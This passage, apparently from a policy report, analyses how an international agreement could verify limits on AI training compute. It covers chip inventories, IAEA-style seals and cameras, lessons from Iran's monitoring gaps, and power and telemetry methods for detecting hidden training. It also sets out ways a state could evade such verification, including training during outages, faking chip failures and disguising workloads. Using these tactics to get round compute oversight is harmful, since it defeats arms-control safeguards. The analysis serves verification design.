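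New chips are relatively easy to bring into such a system because few facilities make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that make cutting-edge AI chips. Notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It estimate that only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most current AI chips. Two or three companies also dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into these chips. The notes propose monitoring memory production as well as the later steps from processor manufacture to server assembly, which would help inspectors compare one firm's records with another's. For example, a chip maker that reported 50,000 chips but had bought enough memory for 80,000 would have to explain the difference.

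Factory records help much less with chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart say that millions of AI chips were in use by 2024 and that, to their knowledge, nobody had tracked them centrally. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server builders or a few large distributors, and then through many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paperwork for every chip is not feasible. A manufacturer's record can prove that a chip exists without identifying its present owner. Smuggling makes owners even harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to a million H100s into China. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the problem should shrink with time, provided that monitoring of new production starts before the old chips wear out.

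Scher and colleagues propose monitoring existing chips in order of cluster size, starting with the largest. Monitoring would begin on the first day of the agreement for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000, by day 100 for those above 100, and within two years for those above 16. All five sites in the example would be monitored immediately if governments had already found them.

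The deadlines roughly match the time that the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, so larger clusters in the same group could reach it before their deadline. By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in about 1.3 days, more than a week before its deadline.

### What a correct inventory leaves unknown

Even if the declared list matches the chips in the racks exactly, the verifier cannot learn from the inventory what those chips did before the count. A state could finish a forbidden training run the week before the inspectors arrived, keep the model and then declare every chip truthfully. The inventory would not include copies of the model because it covers only hardware.

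The inventory also does not show what the chips are doing now, since even attestation confirms only that a chip is genuine and switched on. To check a chip's work, the verifier would need evidence about the computation itself, such as records it could test by sampling.

Sampling also misses chips that the prover never declared, because they add no false entries to the list. The verifier would have to find them through sales or factory records, or by locating the building that holds them.

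## How is knowledge of the chips maintained between inspections?

A baseline inventory is correct for the day inspectors checked it. Inspectors could keep it correct by recounting the chips every week, but few provers would open their data centres that often. Nuclear inspectors have long had the same problem, and much of their equipment is designed to keep earlier measurements valid for longer.

Fuel in a power reactor is a good example. Some operators now run their reactors for 18 months or so between refuellings, and nobody can get at the fuel to count it during that time. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), if a yearly check falls during this period and the core has stayed under seal since the previous check, inspectors leave the fuel in it unverified and rely on the operator's list of what went in. They examine the fuel the next time the operator opens the core.

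### Containment and surveillance

The IAEA uses *containment and surveillance* to maintain its knowledge of nuclear material between inspections. Containment means the walls, containers and other structures that stop anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means watching, either by inspectors in person or with recording devices. Both supplement the counting of material, which remains the basis of the system. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors measure the material again to determine whether any is missing.

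A seal shows whether someone has gained access, but it cannot keep them out. The IAEA uses two types. A passive seal has no electronics and can be used only once, and inspectors identify it by its number and unique markings on its body. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and logs each opening and closing. Cryptography protects the log, and inspectors can read some active seals from a distance. With either type, inspectors must also examine the container and the seal's attachment, because someone could cut through the back of the container and leave the seal on the lid intact.

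*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2014) treats attaining continuity and maintaining it as separate steps. The distinction matters for AI chips because if inspectors mistake a rack of replicas for real chips and then seal it, they will keep counting the replicas as real while the seal is intact.

Chips are in one way easier to account for than nuclear material. A plant that processes uranium powder can never match its records exactly to its measured stock, because every measurement has some error. When the material consists of separate items, the IAEA expects the count to match the records exactly and investigates any difference. Inspectors could hold a chip inventory to the same standard. But seals are harder to use on server racks, because technicians open them frequently, whereas a reactor core can stay sealed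 for a year and a half.

### The same tools in a data centre

Suppose inspectors have just verified 20,000 chips at one of the five sites in the running example. Each server holds eight chips and each rack holds four servers, so the chips fill 625 racks.

The outermost tool is *portal monitoring*, in which the verifier's staff check everything that enters or leaves the site. At nuclear plants, detectors at the openings can pick up radiation from passing material. AI chips emit nothing distinctive, so the guards would have to X-ray or open crates, bags and waste containers. They would log each chip's serial number and the time it passed. If the verifier and the operator each kept a copy of the log, neither could alter it undetected. The verifier could also match departures from one site with arrivals at another, as the IAEA does with shipments of nuclear material. Staff would have to be at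 the gates at all hours, because someone could load a van with chips in a single unwatched hour.

Cameras can cover the racks themselves. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme relies on cameras to ensure that no chips leave after the count. If one camera can cover the fronts of 20 racks and another the backs, each site needs 64 cameras and the five sites need 320. For comparison, the IAEA has 1,563 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide, according to the American Nuclear Society.

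A recorder could store the cameras' timestamped images on site in a sealed box that only the verifier can open, though the prover would probably want to check the images for secrets before they left the building. The IAEA already has written arrangements for sharing equipment with operators while keeping its conclusions independent. Its instruments authenticate their data, so inspectors can tell whether an image came from a particular camera. The instruments also send regular reports on their own condition, so inspectors can learn of a dead battery or a loss of power while there is still time to fix it. Cameras in a data centre would need to take pictures often enough that nobody could remove a server between pictures, but inspectors could review the images later.

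A camera outside a server can't show whether the chips are still inside. A seal on the server or rack would help, because a technician would have to break it to take the chips out. With one seal per rack, the five sites would need 3,125 seals, about an eighth of the 24,800 that the American Nuclear Society lists for IAEA safeguards worldwide. According to an IAEA bulletin, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, and a core group of about 275 inspectors regularly makes visits. Sealing every rack would therefore be a substantial job for an inspectorate, but the IAEA already handles more seals than this.

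An active seal on a rack logs each opening, while a passive one shows only whether it has been broken. The verifier would hold reference pictures of the passive seals and the keys for authenticating data from the active ones. The rack is the weak point because it is built for easy access and airflow, with removable panels and gaps for cables, so someone might be able to empty it without touching the seal. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture. Seals would work better on rooms that staff seldom enter, such as a store of spare chips or a disused hall.

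All of these tools depend on inspectors knowing the building's layout. Guards at the main gate will miss chips that leave by a second loading dock, and cameras in the declared halls will not record a hall hidden behind a false wall. For the same reason, the IAEA asks states for *design information* on each nuclear facility, including its layout, its containment features and how material moves through it. States must provide a first version as soon as they decide to build, and further details during design and construction. The IAEA uses this information to choose where to put its instruments and to list the equipment essential to running the facility.

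Inspectors could visit a data centre during construction, while the cable ducts and the spaces behind the walls are still visible, and compare the building with the drawings. They would have to repeat this comparison after every expansion. Both sides would keep the drawings and dated photographs. On later visits, an unexplained door or power cable would suggest that someone had changed the building. Data centres that predate the agreement are harder to check because their walls are already closed.

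Early involvement also lets the verifier build instruments into the structure. Whitlock, in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, gives the example of Canada's CANDU reactors, which are refuelled while running. Inspectors cannot reach the fuel before it arrives in the storage pool, so since the late 1970s the standard design has included monitors and counters that record the fuel on its way there. An architect could in the same way give a data centre a single loading dock, fixed places for cameras and a protected cable for the verifier's data.

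### How often to read the records

The IAEA bases the timing of its checks partly on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The equivalent for chips is the time that diverted chips would need to finish a forbidden run. Under the example's limit of 10^26 FLOP, all 20,000 chips from one site would need about 145 days, plus the time to move and reinstall them. Inspectors who read the seals every three months would discover the theft nearly two months before the run finished, even in the worst case. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, the same chips would need about a day and a half. Passive seals would then be of little use for timely warning, so the verifier would need active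 seals and cameras that transmit data off site.

Remote transmission is an established technique in nuclear safeguards, though most sites do not use it. The American Nuclear Society counts 137 remotely monitored facilities, compared with 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards. The equipment also stores its data internally, so a broken connection need not leave a gap in the record. A prover may still object to a permanent line out of its data centre, because it would need to be sure that the line carried only the data both sides had agreed to.

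### Custody and use

Gates, cameras, seals and design checks provide *continuity of custody*, meaning evidence that the same chips are still in the same place. Verifying a compute limit also requires *continuity of use*, an unbroken record of what the chips computed.

Inspectors can confirm that chips have stayed in place without learning how they were used. Suppose inspectors sealed all 100,000 chips in their racks on 1 March, with power and network cables connected, and found every seal intact on 1 June. The chips could still have performed about 3.2×10^26 FLOP in those 92 days, enough for three training runs at the limit.

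The IAEA faces a similar problem with research reactors. All the declared fuel may be present even though the operator has secretly used the reactor to make plutonium. Some of these reactors therefore have instruments that measure the flow and temperature of the cooling water, so inspectors can work out how much power the reactor has produced. This can reveal undeclared plutonium production that inspectors would miss if they only counted the fuel.

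Custody of the chips is enough only when they are out of use. If the prover disconnects them and inspectors seal them in a room without power, intact containment means that nobody has used them. An agreement to pause training could take some chips out of service and verify this with fairly simple equipment. Chips that still serve customers need a record of their computation, which might come from taps on the network cables and from log fingerprints that the prover hands over during the work.

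### Repairs, upgrades and retirements

Even when a site's operator is honest, chips enter and leave the site because some fail and are replaced. At the annual fault rate of 0.45% that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an inventory of 100,000 chips would have about 450 failures a year, or 38 a month. If every failed chip is removed and replaced with a new one, about 75 chips enter or leave the site each month. The rate comes from a single supercomputing centre with about a thousand chips, and it may be too low for clusters that train large models continuously. At ten times that rate, about 750 chips would enter or leave each month.

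Planned replacement causes much more traffic. If owners renew their chips every five years, 20,000 leave and 20,000 arrive in an average year.

| Reason for moving chips | Leaving per month | Arriving per month | Total crossings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults, at 0.45% a year | 38 | 38 | 75 |
| Faults, at an assumed 4.5% a year | 375 | 375 | 750 |
| Renewal of all chips every five years | 1,667 | 1,667 | 3,333 |

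Renewal is easier to supervise than these totals suggest. Owners plan it months ahead and move whole racks at a time, so inspectors can be there to check the old chips out and the new ones in. Faults are fewer but unpredictable. When a technician breaks the seal on a rack to replace one chip, inspectors can no longer be sure of the other 31 either. At the lower fault rate, they would have to recheck about 1,200 chips a month. Sealing each server separately would reduce this to 300, but the five sites would then need 12,500 seals. Repairs to fans, cables and power supplies would add to the work with either kind of seal.

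Two IAEA procedures could be adapted so that an inspector need not attend every repair. In the first, an operator reports its activities almost as they happen to a secure electronic mailbox, which helps the agency carry out random inspections at short notice. In the second, software compares the events an operator declares with those recorded by monitoring equipment. Before opening a rack, a data centre's staff could report the rack number, the serial number of the faulty chip and the reason for the repair. The seal would log the opening and a camera would film it. Comparing these records with the reports would immediately reveal any unreported opening, or any report with no matching opening. Staff would keep the old chip in a sealed store until an inspector had examined it.

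Keeping the old chips matters because a prover could report working chips as broken. If the five sites claimed 4,500 failures a year when only 450 chips had failed, the prover would gain 4,050 working chips annually. After about two years it would have the roughly 7,900 needed to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. The IAEA calls removing material in many small amounts *protracted diversion*, and monthly checks can miss it if inspectors look at each month separately. They would need to track the total over years and compare the claimed fault rate with that of similar chips elsewhere. But manufacturers may want faulty chips back under warranty, so the agreement would also have to cover their transport for repair.

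Retired chips are also a problem because many still work. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. If the five sites retired 20,000 H100s a year and sold them in lots of 16, there would be 1,250 buyers, any of whom could be a front for the seller. Destroying the chips, or moving them to another monitored site, would be much easier to verify.

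An expansion brings in builders and lorries and may require openings in walls that inspectors have already checked. The simplest arrangement would be to treat the new hall as outside the monitored area until it is finished. Inspectors would check its design and install cameras before allowing chips in.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Some of this work might be unnecessary if chips could prove where they were. The usual proposal relies on the time that a signal takes to travel. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* between them can be no greater than:

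d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the server. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 km, in case the prover had a faster link. Using servers in several places narrows the area.

A prover can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal arrive early. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from somewhere else. Forwarding the server's question to a chip in another country would not make that chip seem close, because the detour takes time. As with attestation, the main danger is a stolen key, which a device near the server could use to answer for a chip anywhere in the world.

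The formula gives an upper limit, and on real networks, winding cables and busy equipment add to the delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A round trip over that distance in fibre takes only a third of a millisecond. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,250 square miles, so a prover could move chips from a declared site to a secret one across town and still pass the test.

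That accuracy is more useful for export controls, and Nvidia developed its own tool for that purpose. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described the tool as optional software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia now calls it Fleet Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates location from network delays and from data that the chips report about themselves.

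On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing on AI chips) outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was preparing to answer questions in Congress about chips diverted to China at the time, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked this figure and that the company gave no starting date. Nvidia will also continue to make physical checks at customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalties for operators that do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

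The tool would be of limited help in the running example. Converge Digest reports that it can collect data from Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but that attestation works only on the last two. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so none of the 100,000 chips could use attestation. Rival states would also have to agree on who holds the data. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that reads data from the customer's servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, although Tom's Hardware says the company does not automatically receive every customer's location data. China would be unlikely to let an American chip maker hold evidence about its data centres.

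The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to a legal advisory published by Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026 with overwhelming support, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version. Lawmakers were still considering the act on 30 November, according to Voltgrid News. Because the act concerns exports, it would give China no information about chips in American data centres, and the United States none about chips that China makes for itself.

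## What is lost when monitoring is interrupted?

Seals and cameras keep an earlier count valid only while they work and inspectors can reach them. In Iran the IAEA lost its cameras in 2022 and nearly all its access in 2025. It has reported in some detail what it thought it could and could not reconstruct.

### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and more monitoring than its ordinary agreement with the IAEA required. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then abandoned its commitments step by step and had stopped honouring them altogether by 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and check the uranium there, but they could no longer inspect the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that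 enrich uranium.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2022) describes a stopgap that Iran and the IAEA agreed on. The cameras and instruments would keep recording, the data would stay in Iran under seal, and the IAEA would examine it if Iran returned to the nuclear deal. The equipment could run for at most three months without servicing, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* notes that the three months ended on 24 August 2021 without a visit. According to the research organisation Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the board that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently fallen much further.

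The arrangement had already failed at one site, a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where Iran took down the four IAEA cameras after a reported attack in June 2021. When inspectors saw the cameras in September, one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. Bloomberg's *Nuclear monitors say surveillance gear missing in Iran* reports that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. The IAEA could not install replacements until December and was not certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. It concluded that it could no longer fully recover its knowledge of how many rotor tubes and bellows (both centrifuge parts) Iran had made since February, but it still expected to be able to check whether Iran's eventual declarations were consistent with the remaining data.

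In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all the equipment the agency had installed for the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras. The IAEA thought the consistency check might still be possible if the equipment was back within three to four weeks, but twelve weeks later it was still in storage. According to the IAEA's September edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), Iran would now have to hand over all its records for the gap, and inspectors would have to test those records, carry out extra checks and find out whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all of this went well, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water. By 2025 it had given up on restoring continuity of knowledge about them.

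The IAEA kept track of Iran's enriched uranium until the war of June 2025. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors had been at two of the three enrichment plants within the three days before the attack, so the IAEA had a good estimate of the stock on 13 June: 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. By September it had lost continuity of knowledge of this material too. The IAEA had described the loss for the centrifuges as permanent. It did not say this about the uranium, but it called for urgent action.

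Iran later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, then cancelled the agreement on further visits in November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. That month the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where highly enriched uranium had been stored, and asked for access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, records that the agency still had no access and could not verify the size of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges or whether enrichment had stopped.

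In November 2026 the IAEA could not locate Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant, which it had planned to inspect on the day the 2025 attacks began. Inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant that quarter. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, quotes four Western governments as saying that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the other sites. Iran blamed the lack of inspections there on American threats of further attacks.

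### What a recount can restore

The IAEA can probably account for Iran's uranium more easily than its centrifuges because it knows how much uranium there was. If Iran presents the containers, inspectors can weigh the contents, measure the enrichment and compare the results with the figures for June 2025, though bomb damage may make this difficult. They have no such figure for centrifuges made since 2021, so even if they counted every machine Iran showed them, they would not know how many others existed.

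Suppose guards, seals and cameras fail at all five data centres in the running example for 14 days. The verifier still has the list of 100,000 serial numbers, so a recount can establish where the chips are now, as it could for the uranium, but not whether some of them were elsewhere during those 14 days. If the verifier also couldn't monitor a chip factory, it would have the centrifuge problem as well, since the factory could have made unlisted chips.

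A recount, like the first inventory, cannot show what the chips computed. Nuclear material keeps traces of its history. Running a reactor in secret leaves plutonium in its fuel, which inspectors can measure later. The IAEA could calculate, without visiting the Tehran Research Reactor, that nearly all of its used fuel must still be above a certain level of radioactivity. A chip that has spent two weeks training a model holds no comparable trace. The training produces a file of weights, but the prover can copy it to a drive and erase the original.

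### How much computing fits in a gap

The verifier can at least put an upper bound on what it missed. The compute formula gives:

compute in the gap ≤ number of chips × useful speed × length of gap

At the example's useful speed of 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 100,000 chips could perform about 4.8×10^25 FLOP in 14 days, nearly half the limit of 10^26 for a single run. In the same period, the 20,000 chips at one of the five sites could perform about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, and a smaller site with 10,000 chips could perform about 4.8×10^24, or about 5% of the limit.

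This bound holds only if the chips cannot run faster than assumed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise, 8-bit number format when estimating the cost of training runs. An H100 is about twice as fast in that format, so it would deliver about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. The same 14-day gap would then allow 1.2×10^26 FLOP, more than the limit. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, which shortens every period in the table below by 60%.

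Dividing the limit by the speed of the unobserved chips gives the longest gap in which they could not complete a forbidden run:

| Chips unobserved | Limit of 10^26 FLOP | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Threshold of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 35 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |

Scher and colleagues propose the limit of 10^24, and would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Inspectors could take weeks to repair the cameras at one site if the limit were 10^26, but at 10^24 they would have to restore monitoring of all five sites within a working day. At 10^22 they would have only four minutes, which is too short to send a repair team, so enforcing that threshold would require backup instruments that seldom fail at the same time as the main ones.

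The table also assumes a single gap. Large clusters break down often, so developers regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the partly trained model from which they can resume. A cheating prover could train only while monitoring was down, save a checkpoint when it came back and wait for the next failure. Six five-day gaps, each covering all 100,000 chips, would allow 1.7×10^25 FLOP apiece. Together they would allow just over 10^26 FLOP, even though no single gap would look alarming. Gaps at different sites add up in the same way, because the prover can move a checkpoint between them over a cable or on a few drives.

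The verifier therefore needs a running total of unobserved computing across all sites. Over a year, the gaps and any other computing the verifier cannot explain must together stay below about 8% of the chips' capacity for a limit of 10^26, or about 0.08% for a limit of 10^24. Negotiators would have to choose how long an old gap stays in the total, because a half-trained model loses value as methods improve, with no clear cutoff date.

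### Making up for the gap

One remedy is to count all unobserved time as training. Suppose a state has declared a run of 6×10^25 FLOP and then loses 14 days of monitoring at all five sites. The verifier adds 4.8×10^25, which brings the run to 1.08×10^26, over the limit. This gives the state a strong reason to keep the instruments working. But a faulty camera could put an honest state in breach, and a dishonest state would still keep whatever it had trained.

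The charge for unobserved compute also works better under some rules than others. If each state had a yearly training budget, the verifier could deduct the unobserved amount from it. Under a cap on single runs, the state might reply that it had used the time for a separate run below the cap, so the agreement would have to say whether the charge counts towards the next declared run. During a complete pause, there is no allowance to deduct from.

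Switching the chips off stops the compute total from growing. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require this whenever its inspectorate judged that available methods could not give enough assurance. Inspectors or approved devices would then have to verify continually that the chips stayed off. A shutdown suits planned interruptions, such as replacing a camera system, because inspectors can seal the power supply beforehand. After an unexpected failure, a shutdown cannot establish what the chips did in the hours before someone noticed.

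Leaving the chips idle is also expensive. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If they last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.7 million, not counting the effect on customers who lose service. Inspectors cannot check a seal once they have left the country, as they left Iran in 2025. Satellites might help then by showing whether the site still gives off heat.

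Stored records can close a gap completely if the instruments kept recording. If only the line to the verifier's office has failed, inspectors can collect the data from a sealed recorder on site. The 2021 arrangement with Iran relied on such recorders, and it worked only as long as they survived and inspectors could service them. If the recorder has stopped, the only records left are the prover's own. The prover could have written those afterwards, unless it gave the verifier fingerprints of them at the time.

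### Accidents and deliberate failures

The Karaj case shows how hard it can be to find out why monitoring failed. An attack could plausibly have broken the camera, and Iran is unlikely to have bombed its own workshop to stop IAEA monitoring. But an attack does not fully explain why the recording unit was missing from the wreckage, and someone may have taken advantage of the damage to remove it.

A data centre operator could help its case by leaving the failed equipment in place until inspectors arrived. Separate instruments with their own power supplies would also help. If a power cut stops a camera, the battery-powered seals should keep logging, and the chips should have stopped too. The operator would have more to explain if the chips kept running while only the verifier's equipment lost power.

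Inspectors can also learn from the number of failures. If monitoring at an honest site fails twice a year on average, at random times, five honest sites would average ten failures a year in total, and the chance of 18 or more would be under 2%. Simultaneous failures at all five sites would be even more suspicious, though a bad software update could cause them. But a patient cheat would keep to the normal rate and use only the failures that nobody would question.

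The verifier should add every gap to the running total, whatever its cause, because a chip can do as much training during an innocent outage as during a deliberate one. Intent matters for deciding on penalties, which can wait for an investigation, but the verifier must act to limit the damage right away.

An agreement could fix those steps in advance. Under the limit of 10^26 FLOP, for example, an operator might have to report a failure within an hour and admit a repair team within a day. If monitoring was still down after three days, the operator would have to shut down the chips. If the chips were still running after seven days, the other parties could treat that as a violation. By then all five sites together could have performed about 2.4×10^25 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the limit, which leaves some room for earlier gaps.

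Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that Iran's agreement with the IAEA requires a special report on its nuclear material after events such as attacks or earthquakes. The report is due "without delay", but Iran said in November 2025 that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. A government that feared an attack on its data centres might likewise refuse to tell inspectors which ones were still working.

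The IAEA's board gave Iran more time at each meeting, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), and referred the case to the UN Security Council only in September 2026, about 15 months after inspections stopped. In that time, the 100,000 chips in the example could complete 15 training runs at the limit.

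## Can physical limits and measurements rule out large training runs?

A verifier that always knows where the chips are still has to find out whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. The prover's code and records would help, but the prover may refuse to show them. Some methods need access only to the hardware. The verifier can measure power, heat or traffic, cap the flow of data between racks, have the prover wipe the chips' memory at intervals, or keep chips switched off. (Network taps, which record the data itself, reveal more, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats them as the default source of evidence.)

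### Why training looks different from outside

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then change the weights (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so their temperature follows their power use, though more slowly.

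Large training runs also make the power use of the whole data centre rise and fall about once a second, because all the chips compute at once and then exchange results. In inference, customers' requests start and finish at different times, which blurs any such pattern. The exchanges in training are large, since an update can be as big as the model, whereas a rack serving a chatbot mostly receives and sends text. Training chips must also keep the changed weights from one step to the next, while inference can restart at any time from the same approved copy.

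### Measuring power, heat and traffic

The most detailed power measurements come from a probe around a single chip's supply cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one on an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and used the traces to build a classifier that separates training, inference and non-AI work. The optimiser update was especially easy to recognise, because memory speed limits the chip during that step and its power use briefly dips. The four ways they tried of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69%.

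Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. They tested nine chip models for a total of about 117 chip-hours, with 20 families of disguise, and improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. The prover's software can alter these readings, so the results apply to a hostile prover only if the chips have tamper-proof counters, which engineers would still have to build. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for chips that the verifier cannot trust, as a complement to other checks.

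*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that, unlike a classifier, doesn't need examples of training to learn from. Kimpson built it only from recordings of permitted work (inference and idling), and it flags anything that looks different. He then tested it on recordings of open and disguised training. All 23.4 hours of recordings come from one H200 GPU, and the AI work used a small model with 168 million parameters.

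Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in the power supply of a whole data centre. The method needs only a meter on the incoming cable that takes at least two readings a second. But the power data were simulated.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
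| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from each chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% for the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second periods flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected within five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

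All four studies tested disguised training, but some tests were harder than others. Kimpson's disguises were not adapted to his detector. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, the disguises were designed with full knowledge of the previous classifier. This is closer to what a state might manage, and it produced the lowest figures in the table. Their results also combine traffic with the other readings, so they do not show how well traffic alone would work.

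Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a verifier would probably find it difficult to classify a state's chip activity by power use. They were more hopeful if the prover granted temporary access to its code, because the verifier would then have correctly labelled examples from the same machines. The 2026 results are better than this judgment might suggest, but none comes from a working data centre. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips together, while a run in the example uses up to 100,000.

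False alarms become a serious problem at that scale. If every chip in the example had its own probe and raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training, which would mean 3,000 suspect chips at any moment. The verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for ones that persist across many connected chips. A forbidden run would produce these because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a harmless software update installed across a whole site might produce them too.

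Kimpson's method also depends on a good reference recording of permitted work. In one check, when the reference was recorded in a few minutes on one day, the monitor flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. When he left idling out of the reference, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the idle time. False alarms like these are obvious, but a contaminated reference can make the monitor miss training. He recommends that the verifier witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be a physics simulation rather than training.

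The data centre meter is less precise, but hiding a run from it may still slow the run down. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%. In the running example, a run that would normally take 29 days on all the chips would take 56 to 106 days. In the simulation, at least 87% of such runs were detected over a single day. The verifier would have many days to look, but the chance of detection may grow more slowly than if each day were an independent test, because a run that is hard to detect one day may be just as hard to detect the next.

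A power meter could also help limit the amount of hidden computing, whatever its type, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a bound that, leaving aside the limit on the chips' speed, amounts to:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy for declared work + uncertainty in overheads) / lowest energy per hidden operation

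Estimates of computation from power readings are very uncertain because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In calculations based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, power readings alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' peak capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster in less precise formats. With extra restrictions, and with the verifier able to repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the figure falls to 5.9%.

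At peak speed, the 100,000 H100s in the example could perform about 3.2×10^27 operations in a year. If the A100 result carried over to them, a prover could hide up to 5.9% of that, or about 1.9×10^26 operations, which is nearly twice the limit for a single run. The bound is deliberately cautious, so a real prover might be able to hide less, but a verifier could not rely on that.

### Limiting traffic between racks

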